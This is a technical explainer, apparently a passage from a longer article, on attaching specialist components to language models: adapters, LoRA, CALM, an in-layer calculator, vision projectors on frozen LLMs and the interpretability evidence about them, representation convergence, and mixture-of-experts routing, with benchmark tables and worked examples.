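The first matrix compresses the hidden state, σ acts on each number in the result, and the second matrix restores the original length. An MLP layer has the same form, but its middle is wide instead of narrow. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a bottleneck of 64, the two matrices together have 524,288 numbers. An MLP layer that expands the same hidden state to 16,384 numbers has about 134 million.

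Developers often initialise $W_{\text{up}}$ to zero so that the adapter changes nothing at first. Besides the adapters, the 2019 method trained new values for layer normalisation and a new classification layer for each task, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

Because adapters are separate parts, developers can combine them. Pfeiffer and colleagues give the example of Guaraní, a South American language with no annotated data for training a grammatical parser. A developer can train one adapter on Guaraní text and another on parsing in other languages, then use both together to parse Guaraní.

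The function σ prevents a developer from folding the adapter into the surrounding matrices, so the model has to run the adapter as an extra step for every token.

### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or *LoRA* (2021), removes that extra step by leaving out the nonlinear function. It keeps a weight matrix *W* frozen and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to it:

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

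If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, *A* turns the input's 4,096 numbers into 16, and *B* turns those 16 back into 4,096. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained values as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs:

$$16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 131{,}072$$

The full matrix has 16,777,216 weights, so LoRA trains about 0.8% as many. This also saves memory during training, because a standard optimiser keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. For GPT-3, LoRA can cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000 and the memory by a factor of three. However, the change to each matrix can respond to only 16 features of the input and move the output in only 16 directions. In the original tests on four models, including GPT-3, LoRA still matched or exceeded the quality of training all the weights.

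The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, so a developer can add the two once and discard *A* and *B*. For example, let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad A = \begin{pmatrix}0&3\end{pmatrix},\quad W + BA = \begin{pmatrix}2&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 1), the original matrix gives (2, 1) and the LoRA update gives (3, 0), which add up to (5, 1). The merged matrix gives (5, 1) in a single multiplication. The merged model has the same number of weights as the original and runs at the same speed.

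The merged matrix does not show that the 3 was added. Someone who still has *W*, or *A* and *B*, can undo the change, but the running model no longer contains a separate network. Developers can instead keep the update separate and use it as a plug-in, as *DAgent* (2025) notes. LoRA is therefore an attachment only until someone merges it, after which it is a way of training the model further with few computing resources.

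An unmerged update can even have a switch. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, multiplied every LoRA update in a small Qwen model by a number *g*:

$$y = Wx + g\,s\,BAx$$

Here *s* is a fixed scale. With *g* at 1, the model can do the arithmetic the update taught it. With *g* at 0, its hidden states and scores were bit-for-bit identical to the original model's on 100 chat prompts and more than 2,600 arithmetic inputs.

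### Joining two language models with CALM

An adapter or a LoRA update starts untrained, whereas CALM (Composition to Augment Language Models) attaches a language model that already has a speciality, so it fits the term "specialist network" more closely. In *LLM Augmented LLMs*, Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024) joined a small specialist to a larger general model, which they call the anchor, and froze both.

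The two models process the same text side by side. At every fourth layer of the specialist, a learned matrix *P* converts its hidden states $H_A$ to the anchor's width. A cross-attention step then takes queries from the anchor's hidden states $H_B$ and keys and values from the converted ones, and adds its output to the anchor:

$$H_B' = H_B + \mathrm{CrossAttn}\big(H_B,\; H_A P\big)$$

The anchor's remaining layers continue from there and predict the next token, which both models then receive as input. Training adjusts only the projections and the cross-attention, though gradients still have to pass back through the anchor. It needs relatively little data, and the examples should require both models' skills.

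The clearest demonstration of what the connection can do is an artificial task in which the specialist first memorised the numbers assigned to 25,000 strings of letters. It could then replace strings with their numbers 98.1% of the time but was almost useless at arithmetic. The anchor could calculate but hadn't been trained on the strings. On arithmetic expressions written with strings, the specialist scored 0.7% and the anchor 0%. After training on examples that covered only a fifth of the strings, the joined model scored 84.3% on expressions it hadn't trained on. Most of the strings were missing from those examples, so the connection had evidently learned a general way to fetch numbers from the specialist.

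For the realistic tests, the researchers trained specialists on text in about 1,000 languages, many with little written material, and on code. They trained the connections on about 5% and 7% of the same data, respectively. On ten of the rarer languages, the joined model's average score for translation into English rose from 41.7 to 46.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. It beat the anchor in 175 of 192 languages. The table shows accuracy on school maths problems in 25 low-resource languages and on two tests of writing code, HumanEval and MBPP.

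| System | Maths | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| specialist alone | 4.5% | 19.5% | 28.0% |
| anchor alone | 18.6% | 16.4% | 28.6% |
| anchor joined to specialist | 21.4% | 22.5% | 32.2% |
| anchor joined to an untrained network | 17.8% | 20.1% | 27.0% |
| anchor with LoRA, same data and added size | 20.9% | 18.3% | 28.7% |
| anchor trained further on the specialist's data | 19.8% | 24.3% | 43.0% |

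The untrained network is the most useful control because it separates the specialist's knowledge from the effect of the added weights and training. With an untrained network, the gain disappeared on MBPP and the maths problems, but 3.7 of the 6.1 points remained on HumanEval. LoRA came close to CALM on the maths problems. The specialist mattered more in translation, where LoRA beat the anchor in only 82 languages and the untrained network beat it in only 43.

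The paper describes CALM's results on code as on a par with those from fully training the anchor further on code, but CALM scored almost 11 points lower on MBPP. Its advantage is that the anchor keeps more of its earlier abilities. Further training on code lowered the anchor's score for explaining Python programs from 30.4 to 18.9, while the joined model scored 30.5.

Bansal and colleagues estimate that the connection adds about 1.5% to the anchor's weights in an example with two models from the BERT family. However, they count the larger model's vocabulary table once for each of its 24 layers. Correctly counting it only once raises the figure to nearly 5%. The larger overhead in use comes from running the specialist alongside the anchor for every token.

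*NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) connected the first layers of one frozen model to the last layers of another, using a trained network to convert the hidden states between them. One model was a transformer and the other was a recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size memory forward instead of using attention over all earlier tokens. The two had the same tokenizer, width and number of layers, which made the task easier. The combinations wrote well-formed text, but none matched the better of the two original models on multiple-choice questions. One combination used 84.4% less attention memory than the transformer, with accuracy not significantly different from the recurrent model's.

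### A calculator between two layers

The attached part doesn't have to be a neural network. Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, inserted a calculator after layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B and left the model's own weights frozen. For the question "What is 324 times 87332?", their Integrated Gated Calculator works as follows:

- Once the question is complete, an attention step finds the hidden states that matter for the calculation.
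- A small input network converts them into two numbers and an operation. For each digit, it gives a probability to every value from 0 to 9 and to "no digit", and the calculator uses the most probable one.
- Ordinary code multiplies the numbers and gets exactly 28,295,568.
- A small output network turns these digits into changes to the hidden states at the tokens that follow. A gate sets the size of the change separately for each token, and can reduce it to nearly zero when the text needs no arithmetic.

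The input network is much like a probe for digits, except that its result goes back into the model. The input network depends on how the tokenizer divides numbers. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so "87332" becomes "873" and "32", and Dietz and Klakow had to align the calculator's digits from the left as well. Versions aligned from the right often failed to learn, or did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

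The calculator works with whole digits, so a tiny change to the input network usually leaves the calculator's answer exactly the same. The model's prediction error therefore can't be used to improve the input network. Instead, the input network learned from labels giving the correct numbers and operation for each training question. The output network learned from the usual next-token error.

With 17 million trained weights and 10,000 training examples, the calculator produced these results on BigBench Arithmetic, a test with numbers of up to five digits:

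| Task | Llama with an adapter of the same size | Llama with the calculator | PaLM, 535 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| addition | 95% | 99% | 94% |
| subtraction | 88% | 99% | 96% |
| multiplication | 22% | 99% | 91% |
| division | 75% | 98% | 97% |

The adapter is a fairer comparison than PaLM because it had the same training data as the module, while PaLM had only a few examples in its prompt. The module's large advantage over the adapter in multiplication is good evidence that exact calculation helps, and that the gain doesn't come only from the extra weights. Adding a second path that bypassed the calculator lowered the module's final accuracy. Dietz and Klakow suggest that the bypass learned faster but generalised poorly.

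The calculator can't handle numbers longer than a limit fixed before training, which is ten digits in the published version. Each training example needed exactly one calculation, and the study did not test word problems, in which the model first has to work out what to calculate. The gate did not disrupt other tasks, but the arithmetic questions in that test were easy to recognise.

Sketchpad avoids the limit on length by breaking arithmetic into pencil-and-paper steps. At each step, the Qwen model sees an image of three cells, such as two digits and a carry, and outputs the resulting digit, the new carry and the next operation. A conventional program writes these on a sheet and moves to the next cells. Only 2,446 different inputs can occur, so Mohsenvand checked the model's answer to every one. He also proved that a model that answers all of them correctly is also correct for numbers of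 any length, provided the surrounding program works correctly. Without its LoRA update, the model got only 12 of them right. A division takes a median of seven seconds on a laptop, which is slow for a calculator.

### Further training and tool calls

A developer can also train the model itself further or let it call an outside program, instead of attaching a network. In a tool call, the model writes something like "calc(564*848)", a program evaluates it and adds "478272" to the text, and the model continues. The result arrives as ordinary tokens, so the layers don't need a new connection, but the model must learn when to make a call and how to write it.

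Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), in *The Bicameral Model*, compared text calls directly with an attachment. They coupled two frozen copies of a small Qwen model, a primary one that answers the user and an auxiliary one that operates a calculator. The primary model never receives the calculator's output as text. Instead, each model's hidden state is partly replaced by a translation of the other's:

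$$h_a \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,h_a + \sigma f(h_p)$$

Here *f* is a small network that translates the primary model's state $h_p$ for the auxiliary model, and σ is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the receiving state $h_a$. A matching connection runs from the auxiliary model to the primary model. The comparison baseline is the same model trained with LoRA to write calculator calls, with the same number of trained weights.

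| System | Arithmetic | School word problems | Harder word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| primary model alone | 37.7% | 50.0% | 13.4% |
| coupled through hidden states | 95.7% | 36.2% | 15.0% |
| one model with text calls | 99.98% | 49.0% | 32.4% |

The coupling worked, but text calls did better on all three tests. A calculation is short and easy to write down exactly, so passing it through hidden states instead of text has little benefit. The coupling also made the model worse at word problems it could often solve unaided, probably because changing its hidden states disrupted reasoning that already worked.

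The result was the opposite on logic puzzles, where the auxiliary model had to pass many clues to a constraint solver and return a whole table of answers. The coupled pair solved 64.7% of the puzzles, while two models that communicated in text solved 29–32%. The text version's solver session ended without a solution on about a quarter of the puzzles, and the primary model sometimes miscopied a correct table. But the coupled pair depended heavily on familiar wording, and solved only 10.3% when training left out the benchmark's style of clue.

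Further training, even with LoRA, changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. An early version of Sketchpad's update changed the prediction error on ordinary text by less than 1%, but lowered accuracy at following instructions by 16.4 percentage points. Switching the update off avoids this damage, but the version for conversations keeps it on so that the model can determine when to use the sheet. After further training meant to limit forgetting, that version still scored 5.8 points lower than the original model on a new set of school word problems.

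The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, matters less than it once seemed to. John Schulman and others published a study of the two methods in Thinking Machines' *Connectionism* in September 2025. *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the study, reports that LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation if developers configure it correctly.

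### What current models seem to use

In 2025, Dietz and Klakow described five-digit arithmetic as an unsolved benchmark. In October 2026, Mohsenvand gave 220 much harder problems to Sketchpad and ten other models. The three leading models and the open-weight models had a limit of 32,768 tokens. Of the leading three, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every multiplication right, including those with 20-digit numbers, and made mistakes only in sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Sketchpad solved all 220, but its lead of three or four problems over the best two could be chance.

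Most of the errors by the other models, including Gemini, came from reaching the token limit before giving an answer. We would expect this from models that calculate in writing, since a model with a calculator between its layers would have the result before it wrote anything. For arithmetic, the evidence therefore points to further training and written reasoning rather than an attached module. Some released models also support tool calls. Qwen2.5, for example, has its own format for them, which Flamant and colleagues used in one of their comparisons.

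This evidence is indirect and supports few conclusions about abilities other than arithmetic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, so Mohsenvand could test those models only through interfaces that return text. Such a test can't rule out an attached network or establish how a developer divided the work between training and tools. Open weights would reveal a second model or a calculator, because either would need its own place in the architecture, but they wouldn't reveal a LoRA update merged before release.

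## How can a text-only model be made to use images?

Developers can attach an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors, to a language model trained only on text. This works because a transformer's input vectors don't have to match any word's embedding. When both networks stay frozen, the result closely fits the common explanation's idea of a specialist network attached to a finished model.

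### From pixels to input vectors

The image encoder *E* cuts a picture *x* into small squares, called patches, and produces a vector for each. It is usually a transformer too, but one in which every patch can attend to every other. A small network called a projector, *P*, converts these vectors to the length of the language model's embeddings. The language model *f* processes the results, *Z*, together with the embeddings of the question *q*, and predicts the answer *a*:

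$$Z = P(E(x)),\qquad p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [Z;\ \mathrm{emb}(q)]\big)$$

Baseten's *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, the model card for a system of this type, gives typical sizes. The encoder produces 1,152 numbers per patch. The projector joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches into one with 4,608 numbers, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get 6,144 numbers, the length of the language model's embeddings. The two matrices contain

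$$4{,}608 \times 4{,}608 + 4{,}608 \times 6{,}144 \approx 49.5\ \text{million}$$

weights. Each final vector covers 28 by 28 pixels, so a photo of 448 by 392 pixels becomes 224 input vectors.

To train the projector, developers collect pictures with questions and answers. They measure how badly the joined system predicts each answer and pass the error back through the frozen language model, adjusting only the projector.

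Frozen, an early system from 2021, trained an image encoder and a linear map to produce input vectors for a frozen language model, as Eichenberg, Black and colleagues (2021) explain in *MAGMA*. MAGMA itself started from the image encoder of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions, and also put adapters between the layers of the frozen GPT-J. Flamingo instead fed image features into a frozen model's layers through cross-attention, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). In 2022, LiMBeR froze both the image encoder and the language model and trained only a linear map between them.

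### A small projector for a very large model

Systems with small projectors did poorly on hard tests, and researchers blamed the projector's limited capacity. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) kept the projector small but used a much larger language model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which has 743 billion weights and cannot take images as input. The encoder, with 417 million weights, came from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Only the projector was new, and it has 50 million weights, about 0.007% as many as the language model.

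The projector first learned from 131,072 conversations about pictures, written by another model. Because the answers in them contained no reasoning, the image vectors it learned to produce suppressed GLM-5.2's usual reasoning, although none of GLM-5.2's own weights had changed. In an earlier version, described in Baseten's *GLM 5.2 With Vision*, the first 2,048 answers of the next training stage contained no reasoning. That stage restored the reasoning through reinforcement learning on maths problems shown as images, with rewards for reasoning and for correct answers. So a projector can pass on something like an instruction as well as a description of a picture.

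The researchers tested the system on MMMU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 30 academic subjects, and on the harder MMMU-Pro. They also used BLINK, which tests perception, for example by asking which of two points is farther away. Nemotron-3-Ultra, a model with 550 billion weights, used the same encoder with its own projector.

| Test | Random guessing | GLM-5.2 without images | GLM-5.2 with images | Nemotron without images | Nemotron with images |
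|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4% | 63.6% | 71.4% | 60.9% | 67.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2% | 42.3% | 56.8% | 39.7% | 56.9% |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9% | 41.7% | 50.9% | 41.2% | 56.6% |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% | 38.1% | 46.9% |

### Why the no-image control matters

Without the control, 56.8% on MMMU-Pro would look like a gain of almost 45 points over guessing. But GLM-5.2 is already 30 points above guessing when it receives only the text. Many questions can be answered from general knowledge, or from clues in the wording and the answer choices. The images add 14.5 points on MMMU-Pro and 7.8 on MMMU.

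Individual subjects differ in the same way. In accounting, where the picture often contains numbers that the question doesn't repeat, images raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%. In art, accuracy was 63.3% without images and 56.7% with them.

An independent project, *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)*, lacks this comparison. It attaches an image encoder from Google's Gemma 4 to the same frozen language model and reports 52.0% on MMMU. That is twice the score for guessing, but less than the 63.6% that Lee and colleagues measured without images. The 52.0% alone is therefore no evidence that the system uses images. The lower score also doesn't prove that images made the model worse, because the two tests used different settings.

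In a further test with the newer GLM-5.3 and its own projector, images raised the MMMU-Pro score from 41.9% to 62.9%. Moderate noise or changes in brightness had no clear effect, but very strong noise lowered the score to 41.3%, about the same as with no image. This is good evidence that the gain comes from the content of the images.

The study's evidence about the language model's size is weaker. With the same encoder and projectors of the same design, MMMU-Pro scores rose from 31.9% to 45.3% as the model grew from 4 to 14 billion weights, then fell slightly to 43.4% at 32 billion. The two largest models scored about 12 points higher, but they also had different training and could write up to 131,072 tokens per answer, while the smaller ones were limited to 6,144.

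GLM-5.2 and Nemotron scored almost the same, so Lee and colleagues suggest that the task, rather than the language model, limits the scores. The shared image encoder could equally be the limit. GLM-5.3 scored higher with the same encoder and training method, which suggests that a better language model can still help, though the test settings for GLM-5.3 were slightly different.

### Several images and targeted training

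Images raised GLM-5.2's accuracy most on spatial relations (by 24.4 points) and relative depth (by 20.2 points), but lowered it by 14.1 points on judging which of two surfaces is darker.

Images hardly helped on tasks that compare several pictures. With images, GLM-5.2 gave no answer the scoring program could read in 44.5% of cases, compared with 1.7% without them. The program replaced each missing answer with a random choice. If those choices were right about 37% of the time, accuracy on the remaining questions was only about 42%, so missing answers don't explain the whole failure.

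Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to training only on single images and conclude that cross-image comparison does not emerge at any size. Nemotron's results don't fit that conclusion well, because images improved its score on these tasks by 8.8 points.

The researchers then trained the GLM-5.2 projector further on one skill at a time, using 1,000 examples for each. The table shows some of the results on BLINK:

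| Skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| matching the same point in two pictures | 26.2% | 56.4% |
| judging which pictures look similar | 57.8% | 84.4% |
| recognising art styles | 53.8% | 76.9% |
| matching corresponding parts of different objects | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| locating objects | 47.5% | 63.1% |
| counting | 40.0% | 45.8% |

Average accuracy on the other 13 tasks changed by −0.2 to +7.4 points, so training one skill did little harm to the others. The projector therefore had the capacity for abilities that the original training had not produced.

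However, these tests combined all the pictures for a question into one image and scored the answer choices by their probability, so the model didn't have to write an answer. They show that the system can learn to compare parts of a single image, but not that it can compare separate images. Each result also comes from a single training run.

### How independent is the evidence?

Lee and colleagues work for Baseten, which sells hosting for AI models and offers this system to its customers. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the result, but the paper reports its controls and failures in detail. Baseten has also published the system's weights, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

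The outside attempts with GLM-5.2 don't confirm the scores. In *GLM-Local-Vision Checkpoint (Mixed Dataset Step 1000)* (2026), a developer used the same projector-only method to make the model click on items in screenshots. The model produced a well-formed click in 46 of 50 cases, but only two landed within 50 units of the target on a grid 1,000 units wide. The average distance from the target was 564 units, compared with about 521 units between two random points on the grid, so the clicks seem no better than guesses. But this is a poor test of the method because the developer had removed seven-eighths of the language model's expert networks and hadn't finished training the projector.

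Academic studies of smaller models provide better support for the general method. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues connected CLIP's frozen image encoder to a frozen two-billion-weight Gemma model using only a linear map. The combined system's performance was roughly comparable to that of the first version of LLaVA, a seven-billion-weight system whose developers had also trained the language model. It did much worse than a later version of LLaVA, scoring 39.6% against 62.0% on GQA, a test of questions about pictures.

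### Where do the visual concepts come from?

When such a system answers "dog", the concept may have come from the image encoder and projector, or the language model may have built it from simpler features such as shapes and colours.

Early experiments seemed to favour the language model. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to the hidden states at LLaVA's image positions. In the best layer for each picture, on average about layer 26 of 33, the right object's name was the top word at 23.7% of the object's patches. Venhoff and colleagues found a similar delay using sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into interpretable features. Features learned from text began to match the pictures well only around layer 18 of 26.

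But information about an object is concentrated in and around the object's patches long before its name appears. When Neo and colleagues replaced the input vectors at these patches and their immediate neighbours with an average vector, LLaVA stopped mentioning the object in 72% of the descriptions that had included it. Replacing the vectors at a similar number of random patches had this effect in only 2%.

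Lee and colleagues compared two lenses on GLM-5.2. At image patches showing a dog, the logit lens began to detect "dog" only in the middle layers. The Jacobian lens, which accounts for what the later layers tend to do, detected it from layer 12 of 78. In a stricter test with dogs and cats, the Jacobian lens could distinguish the two from the first layer onward, while the logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50.

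A linear probe on the projector's output could also separate an object's patches from the background, ranking a random object patch above a random background patch 96% of the time. Using the language model's layers improved this by at most three percentage points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the adapter provides the visual concepts and the language model translates them into its own vocabulary.

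They also tested this by adding the Jacobian lens's direction for "cat" at the dog's patches, which made "cat" more likely than "dog" in at least 22 of 24 tests. Random directions and the row for "cat" in the unembedding matrix worked at most once. The model still named the animal's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases, so the change affected the category without destroying the rest of the description.

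This is strong evidence that GLM-5.2 uses information about the animal that is present early, but it doesn't fully separate the two explanations. The Jacobian lens includes the average effect of the later layers, so an early reading of "dog" may partly reflect what those layers do with simpler features. The probe only separated objects from background, which is easier than identifying the object. The tests also used only a few dozen pictures, and the result didn't hold for the smaller Qwen3 models. The lens showed little early information in those models, and the same interventions changed at most one answer in 12, although the models had named the animals correctly.

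In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence for early visual concepts in smaller models. They trained projectors between three frozen image encoders and three frozen language models. They then compared the hidden state at each image position with the hidden states of words in millions of picture captions, rather than with single words. A patch showing a tower clock might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". This method found a recognisable meaning for 60–85% of image positions in almost all model combinations and layers, including the input layer. The logit lens found one for fewer than 25% in the early layers.

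The projectors' output often resembled the network's representations of text in its middle layers, around 8 to 16, more than it resembled word embeddings, which is why comparing it with single words misses the similarity. In GLM-5.2, likewise, the closest word embedding to an image vector had an average cosine of 0.059, about the same as for random vectors (0.057). The projector produces vectors that resemble what the model computes after processing words in context, rather than translating a picture into words.

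Krojer and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether a description matched its image patch, and GPT-5's judgements agreed substantially with people's. The researchers didn't test whether these meanings affect the systems' answers.

The late alignment that Venhoff and colleagues found doesn't appear in every model either. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) found it in Gemma but not in Llama 3.1 8B, where the image positions never matched the text features without an extra penalty in the projector's training. With that penalty, the image positions matched from the start in both models. The timing therefore depends partly on how developers train the projector.

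Even when the right visual information is present, the language model may not use it. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) tested two systems, from the LLaVA and Qwen families, on questions about the colour, material or shape of objects. It then used trained probes to check whether the correct answer was present at the object's patches when a system got it wrong.

Because the probe can make mistakes, the researchers also calculated a lower limit on the true share of wrong answers where the system had the evidence but failed to use it. Suppose the probe finds no evidence in 20% of wrong answers, and in 80% of the same cases after the researchers blur the object. If blurring shows how often the probe finds none when the evidence is missing, then at most 0.2/0.8, or 25%, of the original errors lacked evidence, and at least 75% had it. For the real systems, the estimates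 were 84.4% and 70.0%, with lower limits of 77.5% and 61.0%. These limits depend on the assumption about blurring. But increasing the model's attention to the object corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not.

### Do separate networks learn similar representations?

A small projector can connect two networks that learned from different data, possibly because the networks already arrange concepts in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text or from images. The projector would then only have to line up the two arrangements.

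The usual test uses a set of captioned pictures. For each pair, researchers find the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then calculate the fraction of items that appear in both lists. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would score about 0.01. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports scores above 0.3 for vision and language models on two sets of pictures with good captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type. The shared structure occupies only about 100 dimensions, which may help explain why a small projector can be enough.

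The trend towards greater similarity is less certain. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), it weakens for newer language models. The paper also points out that pictures can be similar in one respect and their captions in another. Given a captioned photo of a car, a vision model may match the photo to one of a car in the same pose, while a language model may match the caption to one about the same make in any pose. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that raw similarity scores need a baseline.

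*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* partly answers both criticisms. With detailed human captions, more capable language models did match vision models better. The degree of match had a correlation of 0.66 with scores on a general knowledge test, and adjusting for a baseline did not change this. With short, noisy captions, the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.46. The degree of match did not correlate significantly with mathematical ability.

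Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, went beyond similarity scores and moved directions between models. They used the Jacobian lens to get a direction for each word in Llama 3.1 8B, which has learned only from text, and in a Qwen model that accepts images. They found the rotation that best aligned the two models' directions for 1,446 words, then applied it to words left out of the fit. When they added Llama's rotated step from "dog" to "elephant" to the Qwen model's image vectors for a photo of a dog, the Qwen model reported an elephant.

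The Qwen model was trained on images and text together, which might explain the match, but rotated directions also worked in image classifiers that had never processed text. The classifier result is the most direct evidence that separately trained networks share some usable structure.

The similarity has limits, as Lee and colleagues found when they prepared their projectors. They started from Kimi's own projector and needed to convert its output for another language model. To do this, they looked for a matrix *W* and an offset *c* that would turn Kimi's token embeddings into those of the Qwen3 models, using the 95,369 tokens the models share. They measured the relative error

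$$\frac{\sum_t \lVert W e_t^{\text{Kimi}} + c - e_t^{\text{Qwen}}\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert e_t^{\text{Qwen}}\rVert^2}$$

A perfect map would score 0, and a map that always returned zeros would score 1. The best maps scored between 0.77 and 0.89 on tokens not used to fit them. So the embeddings of even two language models differ by more than a change of coordinates.

This is consistent with Murphy and Brostow's result. They used common whole words, whereas the token list also includes word fragments. They also compared directions that reflect the models' later layers, and these agreed more than the models' fixed unembedding vectors did (0.78 in the late layers against 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). Steering can succeed even with a direction that is only roughly right.

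Because of the poor fit, developers can't convert a projector for a new language model just by comparing vocabularies. They still have to train the projector on pictures.

A small projector works partly because of convergence and partly because many image encoders have already learned from text. The Kimi encoder began as Google's SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learned to match images with captions. In Krojer and colleagues' experiments, systems with CLIP or SigLIP encoders wrote captions that scored 6.8 out of 10 on average, while those with DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, scored 4.4. So a projector can connect a purely visual encoder to a language model, but it works much better if the encoder was already trained on captions.

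In one of Baseten's examples, an early version of GLM-5.2 with images identified a photo of Stephen Hawking 26% of the time, although his name never appeared in the projector's training data. Its most common wrong answers were Einstein, Feynman and Oppenheimer, so the image vectors apparently conveyed something like "famous physicist". GLM-5.2 had to supply the name, but the encoder may have learned to recognise Hawking from captioned photos.

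Khan and Fu (2023), in *Contrastive Alignment of Vision to Language Through Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, matched pictures with captions using separately trained image and text models. Training only a final linear map gave a score of 38.7 for finding the right caption, while training both models fully gave 75.8. Adding small adapters inside both models and adjusting their normalisation raised the score to 75.4 while training only 7% of the weights.

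### Training on text and images together

According to Lee and colleagues, developers now usually train the image encoder and the language model together on text and images, rather than keeping the language model frozen. The language model's weights can then adapt to images, so the encoder becomes more like a built-in part of the model. The advantage of freezing the language model is that its answers to text-only prompts stay the same.

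The frozen approach gives good results for its cost, but they aren't among the best. Baseten's first version scored 55% on MMMU-Pro, a result Baseten compared with that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

Baseten reports that among the leading open-weight models, the Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax families use separate image encoders. These are usually tiny compared with the language model. In Kimi K2.6, the encoder and projector have 466 million weights, or 0.04% of the total. Kimi K2.6 is now a single product, but its encoder began as a separate network, SigLIP, which Moonshot AI trained further.

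Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified has no image encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) adapts its design to compare models with and without an encoder. In the adapted version, each square of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values, passes through normalisation, one matrix and a second normalisation before entering the language model. Because no separate specialist supplies visual concepts, the language model's own layers have to learn to recognise objects.

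The weights of the leading closed models are private, so outside researchers can't check whether these models have a separate image encoder or how much of their training combined images with text.

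## Are built-in experts and lookup tables specialist networks?

Adapters, calculators and most image encoders start outside the language model. Developers normally train mixtures of experts and lookup memories with the rest of the model, though both sound like attached specialists. A mixture of experts replaces an MLP layer with many MLPs, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. A lookup memory such as DeepSeek's Engram stores vectors for short sequences of tokens in a very large table.

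### One token through four experts

A mixture-of-experts layer starts with a router, a matrix *R* with one row for each expert. Multiplying *R* by the hidden state *h* gives every expert a score, and a softmax turns the scores into shares. The layer keeps the *k* experts with the largest shares, rescales those shares to sum to one, and adds up the experts' outputs in that proportion. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, describe the steps like this:

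$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Rh),\qquad w_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in \text{top-}k} p_j},\qquad y = \sum_{i\in \text{top-}k} w_i\,E_i(h)$$

Suppose the hidden state at "Davis" is (1, 2), and the layer has four experts and keeps two.

| Expert | Router row | Score | Share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.09 | not used |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
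| 4 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.01 | not used |

Only experts 2 and 3 run. If expert 2 outputs (0, 2) and expert 3 outputs (4, 0), the layer's output is

$$0.27\times(0,2) + 0.73\times(4,0) = (2.92,\ 0.54)$$

The model adds the combined output of the two selected experts to the hidden state, as it would with the output of an ordinary MLP. The next token may get a different pair of experts, and so may the same token in the next layer. The model therefore makes hundreds of separate selections for the tokens of a biology question, rather than sending the whole question to one "biology expert".

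Built-in experts are meant to add weights to a model without adding much computation. OLMoE, an open research model, has about seven billion weights but uses about one billion for each token, because each layer runs only 8 of its 64 experts. Some designs also include shared experts, which run for every token.

### How the experts come to differ

Nobody gives an expert a subject. The experts and the router learn together from a single objective, which Ternovtsii and Bilak write as

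$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}}$$

The first term is the usual error in predicting the next token. The prediction uses each selected expert's output multiplied by the weight the router gives it, so training to reduce this error adjusts the router as well as the selected experts. If expert 3's output improved the prediction, training raises its weight for similar hidden states.

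The second term penalises uneven use of the experts. An expert that receives more tokens learns more and then receives even more, while others may end up receiving none. In one small model with a standard router, 32% of the experts ended up unused. Neither term refers to subjects such as biology or law, so any specialisation is a by-product.

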